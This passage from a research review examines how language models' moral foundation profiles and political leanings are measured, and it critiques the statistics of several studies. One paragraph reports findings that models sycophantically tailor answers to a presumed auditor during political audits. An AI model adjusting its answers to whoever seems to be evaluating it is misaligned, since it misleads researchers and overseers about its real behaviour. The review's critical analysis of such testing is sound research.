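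All of these models date from 2022 or earlier. Current chatbots have had far more training in how to handle political requests, and the effects in their answers may be larger, smaller or distributed differently.

### Training a model on partisan posts

In *Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies*, He, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a model on each side's writing instead of only naming a side in the prompt. They fine-tuned the smallest chat version of Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, on about 4.7 million tweets by American liberals and as many by conservatives. They paired each tweet with an instruction to write a liberal or a conservative perspective, so a single model learned both.

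The team then had the model write 1,000 posts on each of a range of issues, and compared them with real posts about Covid-19, abortion and the topics that members of Congress tweet about. Classifiers labeled the emotions and moral foundations in each post, and ChatGPT labeled the stance where the data did not already include it. For each feature, the researchers measured how far the model's mix of labels was from the real mix on the same side:

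divergence = Σ p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p is a label's share in the model's posts and q is its share in the real ones. The divergence is zero if the two mixes are identical. The table averages the published results over all issues and both sides. (It leaves out the emotion results for terrorism, which duplicate a row of the stance results and are presumably a copying error.)

| Feature | Original Llama 2 | After training | Comparisons that improved |
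|---|---|---|---|
| Stances | 0.24 | 0.29 | 15 of 32 |
| Emotions | 1.4 | 0.4 | 19 of 20 |
| Moral foundations | 1.23 | 0.52 | 22 of 22 |

Training brought the mix of foundations closer to that of real partisans every time, but it did not bring the mix of stances closer overall. On the 11 issues for which the paper reports both stances and foundations, the stance divergence still rose slightly, from 0.26 to 0.28, so the contrast isn't due to the three features covering somewhat different issues.

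Stances may have had less room to improve because the original model was already fairly close. The result is still useful because He and colleagues measured moral foundations and political positions on the same text, which few studies do, and the two changed separately. A model's posts can come to resemble a party's in the moral concerns they raise without getting closer to the party's mix of positions.

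There are several reasons to be cautious about the exact numbers. The congressional comparison uses only 2,050 real tweets, or about 170 per party on each topic. The training tweets end in April 2020, before the public argument over Covid vaccines had fully begun, and the conservative foundation divergence on vaccines barely improved, from 0.53 to 0.48.

The paper also reports how often the model correctly predicted which side would use a label more, but some of these figures must be wrong. With three possible stances, the accuracy on an issue can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, yet the paper gives several values of 0.8 and 0.9.

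As in the earlier experiment, every prompt named a side, so the study shows what a model can learn to imitate but not how Llama 2 writes in response to a neutral question.

### Persuasive arguments

*Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) examines arguments written with no assigned political identity. The arguments came from an Anthropic experiment in which people and Claude 3 Opus, the company's leading model in early 2024, argued for 56 claims, including that shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat. Claude wrote arguments of about 250 words under four prompts, which asked for a compelling case, an expert's rhetoric, strict logic or freely invented facts. Readers found Claude's arguments about as persuasive as the human ones.

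Claude's arguments contained an average of 12.09 moral words, compared with 9.91 in people's arguments. The table combines the published averages for virtue and vice words and adds the foundation shares calculated from them.

| Foundation | Claude: words per argument | People: words per argument | Claude: share | People: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 5.07 | 4.26 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Fairness | 1.68 | 1.17 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
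| Loyalty | 1.83 | 1.74 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Authority | 1.93 | 1.49 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Sanctity | 1.61 | 1.27 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Claude's arguments were more moralized than people's, but the mix of foundations was nearly the same. Care made up 42% of the moral words in Claude's arguments and 43% in people's arguments for the same kinds of claims. A high care score means little without a human baseline like this one, because the 42% alone might look like a strong preference for care.

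The individual words differ more than the totals do. "Suffering" appeared about ten times as often per argument in Claude's text as in people's, and "dignity" and "integrity" were also much more common in Claude's. People more often wrote "love", "country", "racism" and "bullying". Claude's moral vocabulary seems more abstract, with general nouns where people tend to name a particular wrong. A five-number profile doesn't show this difference, because "suffering" and "bullying" can both count toward care.

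Even the difference in the total is less certain than the paper suggests. The analysis compares moral words per argument without adjusting for argument length. If the human arguments averaged about 205 words rather than 250, human and model arguments would have the same density of moral words.

The data also seem to contain every argument three times. There are 672 arguments by Claude, but 56 claims and four prompts make only 224, and all the published word counts are multiples of three. Counting each argument three times doesn't change the averages, but it makes the margins of error too small by a factor of about 1.7. With wider margins, the difference in total moral words is still clear, but of the ten virtue and vice categories, only words about cheating would still clearly differ.

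The word list is also in some doubt. The paper names the eMFD, but only about 5% of the words in Claude's arguments matched it, compared with roughly 60% in the fairy tales discussed earlier (after dropping stop words), so the program may have used a cutoff or a shorter list.

Carrasco-Farré did not measure political leaning, and these arguments would be poor evidence of it because the experimenters chose the claims and told Claude which side to argue.

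### News summaries

When a model summarizes an article, much of the moral vocabulary comes from the journalist and the people quoted. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) tested what models keep of that vocabulary, using Llama-3-70B, Command R+ and DeepSeek R1, three models whose weights anyone can download. The models summarized 60 news articles in at most 200 words each. People had already marked the morally loaded words in the articles and assigned each to a virtue or vice.

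When asked simply for a summary, the models kept an average of 5.0 to 5.9 of the marked words per article. The full collection of 400 articles has about 24 marked words per article, so a default summary keeps perhaps a quarter of them. When the models were given the list of marked words and asked to preserve as many as possible, they kept about 10. A short summary has to drop some of these words, but the models were clearly dropping more than the length limit required.

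The mix of foundations changed too. Liscio and colleagues compared the proportions of the ten virtue and vice categories in each article and its summary, using a measure that is zero when they match. The measure ranged from 0.26 to 0.29 for plain summaries and from 0.17 to 0.19 when the models had the list. Part of this improvement is automatic, since five or six words can't match the proportions of ten categories very closely.

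Summaries lose some of the articles' moral words because they leave out quotes. Quotes made up 9% of the articles' text but contained 16% of the morally loaded words, and plain summaries included only about one quote each, compared with more than four per article. A summary can therefore have a low moral word count because the model paraphrased an angry quote, which reveals little about the values in its other answers.

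Eight media experts also compared summaries of 24 of the articles. On a five-point scale for preserving the moral framing, they gave plain summaries an average of 2.83 and summaries that used a list of words picked out by a trained classifier 3.96. Their most common complaint about plain summaries was lost moral framing, and they rarely noted any that had been added.

Added framing was more common when the prompt told the model to find and preserve the moral words itself, making up 23% of the experts' comments in that condition. The researchers suggest the models may be projecting their own moral biases onto neutral passages. It could also be that a model told to preserve moral language tends to add some when it finds too little.

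The study did not measure the political leaning of the summaries, although it balanced its sample of articles by ideology. Comparing summaries of left-wing and right-wing articles would show whether models remove one side's moral language more than the other's. Going by the published results, nobody has yet made this comparison.

### Advice, and stories written to order

Moral foundations can also appear in what an answer recommends, whatever words it uses. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) asked models for advice on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work to a manager. Another model, GPT-4o, then judged whether the advice affirmed the foundation at stake. Advice not to oppose an authority figure, for example, scored high on authority.

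Scoring responses with another model avoids many of the problems with counting words. For example, "Your boss has no right to treat you like this, so don't obey" contains an authority word under most lists but advises defiance. But the score depends on the other model's judgment, and on dilemmas in which affirming a value points to one clear course of action.

Jung and colleagues compared these scores with the same models' answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. If the questionnaire predicted behavior, models that scored higher on a foundation would have given more advice that affirmed it. The match was poor for sanctity, the foundation whose results the paper presents in most detail, and they conclude that the questionnaire does not reflect how models behave in practice. They did not measure the political leaning of the advice.

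In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) had a much newer model, GPT-5.4, write 4,532 short moral scenarios, each meant to involve one or two particular foundations. They checked the scenarios with the eMFD, and only 318 (7%) failed.

This suggests that a recent model can write text with a specified moral vocabulary, but the check was fairly easy to pass. One requirement was at least as many moral words as non-moral ones under the eMFD, which the fairy tales met on average without being designed to. The themes also came from a model that had been given the eMFD, so the check partly measured the dictionary's own influence. The researchers chose the foundations, so the scenarios don't show which ones GPT-5.4 favors by default.

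### What still rests on ratings

Few published studies appear to score the default text of current models for moral foundations. Newer models have replaced Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 and DeepSeek R1, and the work on GPT-5.4 used text written to a specification.

Studies of political leaning have made more use of free text. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), for instance, compares the wording of models' answers with that of Republican and Democratic legislators, and uses a model to label policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. It also measures sentiment toward public figures, but it does not measure the five foundations.

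Most general claims about models' moral profiles therefore rest on ratings, in which models choose numbers on a scale. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests for models, lists four main instruments based on Moral Foundations Theory: the vignettes, two versions of the questionnaire, and the original dictionary. Only the dictionary scores free text. Claims that models value care and fairness above loyalty, authority and sanctity, or that their profiles resemble those of liberals, come mainly from ratings. These claims may also be true of what models write, but the text studies so far don't establish that.

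Scoring the neutrally framed texts from the Swedish election study described earlier for moral foundations would show whether models that take the same position defend it on different moral grounds. This would not be hard, since the study already has labeled texts by six recent models. The main obstacle is that the word lists would need a Swedish version that people had checked against their own reading of the texts.

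## What do models answer on moral questionnaires and vignettes, and do the answers hold up?

The main studies comparing models' questionnaire answers with those of liberals and conservatives disagree. In 2023, researchers found that GPT-3 and similar models answered most like conservatives. In 2025, another team found that newer models answered like neither side. The second team also used a different method, and both results depend a good deal on how the researchers measured similarity.

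### Like conservatives, or like nobody?

Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave the full MFQ to four versions of GPT-3 and to PaLM, a Google model with 62 billion parameters. They asked each question 50 times and kept the most common answer. To compare a model with a group of people, they added up the differences on the five foundations:

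distance = Σ |model's score − group's average score|

Each foundation is scored from 0 to 5, and a distance of 1 means an average gap of 0.2 points per foundation. The table gives the distances to two of the human samples.

| Model | Internet volunteers: liberals | Moderates | Conservatives | US students: liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Babbage | 6.87 | 4.32 | 3.23 | 7.37 | 4.52 | 2.60 |
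| GPT-3 Curie | 6.10 | 5.15 | 4.77 | 6.53 | 3.75 | 4.10 |
| GPT-3 DaVinci2 | 4.03 | 1.48 | 1.23 | 4.83 | 2.98 | 2.57 |
| GPT-3 DaVinci3 | 4.03 | 3.42 | 2.77 | 3.87 | 2.62 | 2.90 |
| PaLM | 3.88 | 2.75 | 2.77 | 4.38 | 1.53 | 2.10 |

Every model was farthest from the liberals in both samples. It is less clear whether the models resembled conservatives, because three of the five were closer to moderate US students than to conservative ones. A third sample, of Korean students, adds to the doubt, because DaVinci3 was closest of all to moderate Koreans (a distance of 1.82) and almost as close to liberal Koreans (1.83).

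This way of measuring distance also places a model closer to conservatives when its ratings vary little across foundations. Conservatives' average relevance ratings, as published by Graham and colleagues in 2012, are all fairly close to 3. A respondent who answered 3 to everything would be 0.96 away from those conservatives and 3.41 away from the liberals. DaVinci2, the most human-like GPT-3 model in the volunteer sample, was 1.23 and 4.03 away. It rated care and fairness highest and authority lowest, so its answers did depend on the questions, but its ratings varied less than a liberal's, and that alone could make it look conservative.

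Some of the answers also depended on an irrelevant detail of the prompt. Each prompt included a practice item, such as "The sky is blue", with a sample rating that the researchers varied. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero, so the sample rating was almost the only thing that could change an answer. DaVinci3 gave the same answer every time on five of the first ten questions, but on three others the standard deviation of its answers was more than one point.

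In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) tested four later models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a DeepSeek chat model and an uncensored version of the open model Vicuna. They used only the half of the questionnaire that asks how much respondents agree with moral statements. They pooled the four models' answers and compared them with those of the liberals and conservatives in the 2009 study by Graham and colleagues.

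The table shows how far the models' default answers, given with no political role in the prompt, were above each group's average. The effect size d is this gap divided by the standard deviation of the answers, and researchers usually call a d of 0.8 or more large.

| Foundation | Above liberals (points) | d | Above conservatives (points) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
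| Fairness | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 1.17 |
| Loyalty | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Authority | 1.30 | 1.51 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Sanctity | 1.70 | 1.71 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The models agreed more than both liberals and conservatives did on every foundation. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues conclude that the models were not broadly biased toward either side. They also point out that pooling may hide differences between the models, so the average profile may not describe any one of them well.

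### Do models simply agree with everything?

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of content, is an obvious explanation for scores that are all too high. In its simplest form, it adds the same amount to every rating, so the gaps between the models and a human group should all be equal. On this reading, the models answered like conservatives who agree a little more with everything. Their gaps from conservatives average 0.70, and a uniform shift of that size accounts for 95% of the squared distance between the two profiles. For liberals, the best uniform shift accounts for 70%.

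Acquiescence need not add the same amount everywhere, though. Suppose a respondent strongly agrees with a fraction t of the statements whatever they say, and answers the rest as a liberal would. The expected gap for each foundation is then:

gap = t × (5 − liberals' average agreement)

The gap is largest on sanctity and loyalty, where liberals agree least. With the liberal averages published in 2012, the best fit is t = 0.40, which accounts for 91% of the squared distance. So the default answers resemble those of a liberal who says yes to two in five statements regardless of content about as much as they resemble those of a generally agreeable conservative, and five averages aren't enough to tell which description is right.

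What happened when Smith-Vaniz and colleagues assigned roles is more informative. They asked the models to answer from the perspective of a liberal or a conservative, and separately gave them detailed personas. The table compares each set of answers with the real group on the same side. (The signs come from checking the published comparisons against one another.)

| Foundation | Liberal role | Liberal personas | Conservative role | Conservative personas |
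|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | +0.22 | +0.29 | +0.80 | +0.56 |
| Fairness | +0.09 | −0.07 | +0.63 | +0.29 |
| Loyalty | +0.20 | −0.16 | +0.80 | +1.13 |
| Authority | −0.29 | −0.54 | +0.44 | +1.38 |
| Sanctity | +0.03 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +1.38 |

The surplus nearly vanished in the liberal role, where agreement with the sanctity statements fell by 1.67 points from the default. A fixed habit of agreeing would have raised the scores in both roles, so the models' agreement depended on the role. In the conservative role, they still agreed more than real conservatives on all five foundations.

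Smith-Vaniz and colleagues found that the models' default answers differed significantly from their answers in a conservative role only on fairness, and suggested that the models' basic reasoning may resemble the models' own idea of conservatism. A simpler explanation is that a conservative role gives a model little reason to reject statements about duty, chastity or national pride, so it still tends to agree with them, as it usually does. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

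The questionnaire is poorly suited to testing whether models tend to agree regardless of content, because agreeing with any scored statement raises the score for a foundation. It does include a check question about whether being good at math is relevant to morality, which a model that rated everything as relevant would fail. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 passed this check in every usable run of a 2024 experiment, so those two models were not simply rating everything as relevant.

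The order of the answer options also affects the answers. Jung and colleagues gave the MFQ to 17 models with the options listed from lowest to highest, then from highest to lowest. Depending on the model, only 40% to 72% of the answers stayed exactly the same. A bias toward certain positions or numbers is a more likely cause than acquiescence, because a model that tends to agree would favor the same answers in either order.

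When the statements were reworded, 41% to 85% of the models' answers stayed the same, which is within the normal range for people, judging by 144 Americans who answered both versions. In all these figures, even a one-step move on a six-point scale counts as a change.

### Answering in character

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues based 14 conservative and 14 liberal personas on surveys by the Pew Research Center. One conservative persona was a 61-year-old who owns a hardware store in small-town Iowa and is losing business to chain stores. One liberal persona was a 27-year-old technology founder who mentors young Asian women.

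The conservative personas scored furthest above real conservatives on authority (d = 2.64) and sanctity (d = 2.30), the largest effects in the study. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues think the models were exaggerating a cultural stereotype. The liberal personas showed less respect for authority than real liberals do. A researcher who used these personas to simulate an electorate would therefore overestimate how divided it is.

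However, the effect sizes make authority stand out more than it should. The conservative personas were also 1.13 points too high on loyalty, close to the 1.38 points on authority, but the d for loyalty was only 0.89. Because d divides the gap by the spread of the answers, it becomes very large when a model gives nearly the same answer every time.

Some of the exaggeration may also come from the descriptions. The store owner's description includes "Protestant values emphasize hard work and family responsibility", so the models were given a moral outlook as well as an age and a job. Prompts with only demographic facts would show how much the models infer from those facts.

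Abdulhai and colleagues had seen a similar problem with a one-line prompt. Telling DaVinci2 that it was politically liberal reduced its distance from the liberal volunteers from 4.03 to 2.53, but telling it that it was conservative increased its distance from the conservatives from 1.23 to 2.44, partly because it gave fairness less weight than real conservatives do. The conservative role also lowered fairness in the 2025 study. Simon Münker had several models fill in the questionnaire repeatedly with political personas and likewise found that they struggled to reproduce the real groups' answers.

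### From principles to cases

Someone who says fairness matters a great deal should also condemn cheating. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues tested models for this consistency by giving them the MFQ, which asks about principles, and 68 of the MFV's vignettes, which describe concrete wrongs, in the same conversation. They ran each model 200 times, with the vignettes first in half the runs. Only GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 gave enough usable answers. Google's Gemini Pro produced three valid runs, and Meta's Llama 2 gave answers too long for its length limit.

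The researchers treated each run of a model as one participant. They used the five questionnaire scores to predict how harshly the model rated each kind of wrongdoing in the same run, and measured how much of the variation the scores explained (R²). In people, the scores explain 17% to 38% of the variation, and each foundation's score helps predict judgments of that foundation's vignettes. The scores explained 1% to 6% for GPT-4 and 4% to 10% for Claude.

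Nunes and colleagues call this hypocrisy, but the comparison with people is doubtful because people differ in their values, while runs of the same model differ mainly by chance. A model that always scored about 4.5 on fairness and always condemned cheating would be coherent, but its runs would differ only by noise, so scores on one test could not predict scores on the other and R² would be near zero.

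The answers were consistent within each test, which partly answers this objection. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency, would be close to zero if runs differed only by independent noise. It averaged 0.81 for GPT-4's questionnaire answers and 0.72 for its vignette ratings. Some runs therefore scored a foundation consistently higher than others did, but these differences mostly did not carry over from the questionnaire to the vignettes, and the only clear match for GPT-4 was on loyalty.

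Claude's questionnaire answers were much less consistent (0.46) than its vignette ratings (0.91). In runs where it scored higher on sanctity, Claude also rated every kind of wrong more harshly, including cheating and disloyalty. This suggests that some of the differences between runs may reflect a tendency to choose higher numbers rather than a change in values.

### Do the scores predict advice?

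Jung and colleagues avoided the problem of treating runs as if they were people by comparing different models in the advice experiment described earlier, which covered 16 models and 227 dilemmas. Questionnaire scores predicted the advice poorly for all five foundations, with correlations that were negative or only weakly positive.

The models gave such similar advice that a stronger link would have been hard to find. The table shows the share of dilemmas in which each model's advice affirmed the foundation at stake.

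| Foundation | Lowest model | Highest model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Fairness | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Loyalty | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Authority | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Sanctity | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The highest- and lowest-scoring models differ by only 0.11 on authority, and some of that is noise. GPT-4o's judgments of the advice matched people's 88% of the time. With 16 models, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence against using the MFQ to choose between similar models, but weaker evidence that the scores are unrelated to behavior in general.

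The averages have a familiar order, with fairness and care at the top and loyalty and authority at the bottom. This may not support the questionnaire results, because the order could come from the choice of dilemmas. Those about authority and sanctity came from Reddit, while the others came from an existing collection, and deferring to the boss may have been worse advice in the cases the researchers picked.

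Using a different test, Abdulhai and colleagues had reached the more optimistic conclusion that questionnaire scores go along with differences in behavior. They looked for short prompts that raised each of DaVinci2's foundation scores, then used the same prompts while someone asked the model to donate to Save the Children. The model offered $93 on average with no such prompt, $88 with the prompt that raised care, and $145 with the prompt that raised loyalty.

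The loyalty prompt told the model, "You would sacrifice yourself for your country". A sentence about sacrifice could raise both the loyalty score and the donation, even if the score doesn't predict donations. The profile also failed to predict the effect of giving the model a political identity. Prompts that raised loyalty, authority or sanctity all increased donations, but telling the model it was conservative cut them to $24.

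### Asking again on six platforms

The ratings are fairly repeatable if the prompt stays the same, whatever they measure. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues gave six public chatbots the same 90 vignettes five times, in a different order each time, and collected 2,700 ratings from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong).

They measured stability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between vignettes rather than between repeated ratings of the same vignette. The ICC is 1 if a chatbot gives each vignette the same rating every time. The table's last column shows how much more harshly each chatbot judged violations of care and fairness than violations of the three binding foundations.

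| Chatbot | ICC, all vignettes | ICC, loyalty | ICC, sanctity | Care and fairness minus binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Claude | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Grok 3 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Mistral | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Gemini's ratings of individual loyalty vignettes were almost unrelated from one run to the next, but this matters less for a profile than for single ratings. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is low whenever a chatbot rates all the vignettes in a group about the same, because there are few real differences to reproduce. Averaging over all the loyalty vignettes also cancels out much of the noise, so a foundation score is steadier than a single rating.

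All six chatbots judged violations of care and fairness more harshly than binding violations, and they rated loyalty violations mildest on average (1.50, compared with 2.86 for fairness). Oliver and colleagues did not compare these ratings with human ratings, so the results don't show that the chatbots have liberal values. Americans also find the physical harms in this collection worse than the acts of disloyalty.

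The prompt may also have made the answers look more stable than they would be in ordinary use. In it, the researchers told the chatbots they were in a study of ethical decision-making and their answers should reflect consistent patterns of moral reasoning. After the chatbots gave their ratings, the researchers told them their answers had revealed coherent moral patterns and asked them to describe their own politics. In 21 of 30 cases, the answer was progressive.

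A model's answers to moral questionnaires may depend on who seems to be asking. Researchers reported in 2026 that audits of models' political leanings partly capture sycophancy toward the presumed auditor, meaning that a model adjusts its answers to suit the kind of person it infers is testing it. Moral questionnaires probably have the same problem, since a rating scale and a mention of an ethics study suggest an academic psychologist. Repeating the test five times with the same introduction would not reveal this, because the presumed auditor would not change. It would be better to vary what the prompt says about the person asking and see whether the profile changes.

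Meltem Aksoy gave the MFQ-2, the newer questionnaire that separates equality from proportionality, to four models in eight languages and found that their moral profiles varied with the language. People in different countries also answer differently, so this variation isn't necessarily a flaw. A model's answers in Arabic might reflect the views of Arabic speakers, or the translated statements might mean something slightly different. Telling these explanations apart requires a human baseline in each language, and a profile measured only in English doesn't necessarily describe the model in general.

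### Do the choices form a ranking?

A model rating wrongs one at a time can call them all very wrong. Forcing it to choose the worse of two prevents this and also tests whether its choices are consistent. If it judges harm worse than disloyalty and disloyalty worse than desecration, it should judge harm worse than desecration. Without this property, called transitivity, no ranking of the wrongs can match all its choices.

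Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models in this way in *Do large language models rank moral values?* Their vignettes covered seven principles: authority, fairness, liberty, loyalty, sanctity, physical care and emotional care. They presented all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in two orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They could read off the probability that the model assigned to each answer, so they did not have to repeat each question.

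In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable choices formed a ranking. The model followed the ranking decisively, with a probability of at least 0.9 for every pair, in only 8 of those 36, and 6 of the 8 came from GPT-5.2. The researchers also tested whether a model was switching between several rankings, as someone who sees merit in more than one moral view might. That explanation fit 13 sets.

Wasson and colleagues describe this structure as partial and unstable, but it is far more than chance would produce. There are 2²¹ ways to choose one item from each of 21 pairs, and only 7! of them form a ranking, so random choices would produce one about once in 400 sets.

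However, swapping which vignette came first changed the ranking, or which choices contradicted it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. At one level of severity, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs. When the researchers swapped the order, physical harm fell to second from last, and most of the other principles changed places too. A tendency to pick the first option, or the second, would cause reversals like this.

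The researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, which hid the instability. Four of the five models then had a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match any of the individual sets. An invented example with three principles shows how this can happen. Each number is the probability of judging the first wrong to be worse than the second.

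| | Harm over disloyalty | Disloyalty over desecration | Harm over desecration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Set 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

In Set 1, harm ranks as worse than disloyalty, disloyalty as worse than desecration, and desecration as worse than harm, so the rankings form a cycle. Set 2 has the reverse cycle. The average ranks harm as worst, then disloyalty, then desecration, but neither set contains that ranking.

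This caution applies to nearly every profile in this field, because a foundation score is an average over items and usually over runs. The average can usefully summarize how often a model's outputs favor one concern over another, but it does not show that the model applies a stable order of priorities to each case.

Wasson and colleagues had to turn off the models' step-by-step reasoning to read the probabilities in this test, and models that reason before answering may be more consistent. They also left out Claude because it doesn't provide those probabilities. Human raters had judged the physical harms worse than the disloyal acts at each of the six levels of severity, so the top and bottom of the averaged ranking may reflect the vignettes more than the principles.

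### What the choice of items does to a profile

The same problem is easier to see in the Moral Composition Arena, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues built from 229 good and bad acts for *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026). Ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, repeatedly compared two people, each described by one act, and chose the morally better one. The researchers turned these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Every act starts at 1000, and the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser.

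Averaged over the ten models, the ratings were 1019 for authority acts, 1009 for loyalty, 1005 for fairness, 994 for care and 972 for sanctity. Authority was highest in eight models, and sanctity was lowest in all ten. Interpreted as a moral-foundation profile, these ratings would suggest that current models value authority above care, which would contradict most of the other evidence.

But the ratings are of individual acts, which differ in more than their foundation. The collection combines 94 acts from the MFV, 55 from two other published sources, and 80 examples of extreme virtue or wrongdoing that the researchers added. Suppose a model rated every good act 1100 and every bad one 900, regardless of foundation. A foundation with 60% good acts would average 1020, and one with 36% would average 972. A gap about the size of the one between authority and sanctity could therefore arise without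 any preference between the two.

This kind of average would not measure how much weight a model gives a foundation, even if the good and bad acts were balanced. A model that gives authority more weight should rate respectful acts higher and defiant acts lower, and the two changes cancel out in the average. If one model rates respect at 1100 and defiance at 900, and another rates them at 1300 and 700, both average 1000, although the second gives authority much more weight. The gap between the ratings of good and bad acts would be a better measure. Sanctity's low average could even mean that the models rate degrading acts especially low.

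The arena mainly tested whether ratings of single acts predict judgments of people who have done two things, and here the answers held up better. The sum of the two acts' ratings explained 73% of the variation in how the models rated the person. The main exception was that the models rated a person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong about 35 Elo points above a person with two minor virtues, even though the sums were nearly equal. A gap of that size means winning about 55% of the time. Judgments of concrete acts therefore predict judgments of slightly more complicated cases of the same kind reasonably well, though this is a much easier test than predicting advice from abstract principles.

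Zhang and colleagues already have most of the data they need to separate the models' priorities from the effects of which acts were chosen. Three people rated how good or bad each of the 229 acts was, without seeing the models' answers. Comparing their ratings with the models' for each moral foundation would show whether the models judge violations of authority more harshly than people do.

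## Do models with similar political leanings have different moral profiles?

Models with similar political leanings probably do have different moral profiles, but nobody has shown it directly. Language models differ in how harshly they judge disloyalty, cheating and impurity, and some of those differences don't correspond to a left or right leaning. A direct test would measure the moral profile and political leaning of the same models, then compare models that lean the same way. Each existing study does only part of this.

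### How 21 models compare with Americans

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate 116 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). The models came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received each vignette in a separate request, so earlier vignettes could not influence later ratings. The vignettes also cover liberty and include control items that break a social norm but no moral rule, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone.

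The human baseline is the average rating that a sample of Americans gave each vignette in a study published in 2015. For each developer and foundation, Kirgis computed:

difference = Σ (model's rating − average human rating) ÷ number of ratings

If people rate a disloyal act 2.0 on average and a model rates it 1.2, that vignette contributes −0.8.

The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did, but on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more mildly. The gap was largest for loyalty, and OpenAI's models rated loyalty violations especially mildly. Kirgis describes the overall pattern as a liberal slant.

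The fairness result only weakly supports that description, because the fairness vignettes are mostly about cheating, and people's ratings of them have no clear relation to ideology. The baseline also averages over Americans of all political views. A typical liberal would differ from it too, so the gaps don't show whether the models are more liberal than liberals.

The loyalty gap may reflect the weight models give to honesty rather than their politics. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train their models to value. In one vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. What he says may well be true, so a model that gives honesty a lot of weight could rate the joke as a minor wrong. A partisanship score built from the five foundations would then count a preference for honesty as a lean to the left. The study did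 not test this explanation.

### Which foundations move together

Kirgis also checked whether models that rate violations of one foundation harshly do the same for another. Ratings for loyalty, authority and sanctity were correlated with each other, as the theory predicts. Care and fairness were not strongly correlated, but care was correlated with authority and sanctity. Kirgis thinks this is because all developers try to prevent toxic outputs, whatever other values their models express.

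People who value care usually value fairness too. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.61 between the two in a Norwegian sample, and correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 among the three binding foundations. Those figures come from the MFQ-30 questionnaire, whose fairness items are more about rights and equal treatment, so part of the contrast with the models may come from the questionnaire.

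A score that adds care and fairness together loses little information if models that score high on one also tend to score high on the other. Otherwise, models with the same total can have quite different mixes of the two, as in the earlier example.

Kirgis used principal component analysis to find the main ways in which the models differ. This method finds the axis along which the models vary most, then the perpendicular axis that accounts for the most remaining variation. The first axis mainly reflected loyalty. The second ran from models that judged sanctity violations harshly to models that judged fairness and liberty violations harshly.

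The weighted sum described earlier (care plus fairness, minus the other three) captured about 85% of the squared distance between American liberals and conservatives, but it would miss most of both differences between models. Suppose two models differ only in loyalty, by an amount x. Their scores also differ by x, so the sum captures x² ÷ 5 of a squared distance of x², or 20%. If one model is instead x higher on sanctity and x lower on fairness, the scores differ by 2x, and the sum captures 4x² ÷ 5 of a squared distance of 2x², or 40%. These examples are simplified, since every foundation contributes something to each of the real axes.

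The axes are also less certain than the average gaps. According to the paper's appendix, the analysis covered 16 sets of responses to 100 questions, which doesn't match the 21 models and 116 vignettes in the main text.

For xAI's models and the OpenAI models that don't reason step by step, Kirgis multiplied each of the three most likely ratings by its probability and summed the results. For the other models, Kirgis averaged ten answers. If the three probabilities add up to only 0.95, the first method turns a rating of 2.0 into 1.9, which could slightly exaggerate OpenAI's low loyalty ratings. This can't explain why OpenAI's models formed their own cluster, because xAI's models were scored the same way and came out closer to the human baseline.

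### Explanations, and drift from the baseline

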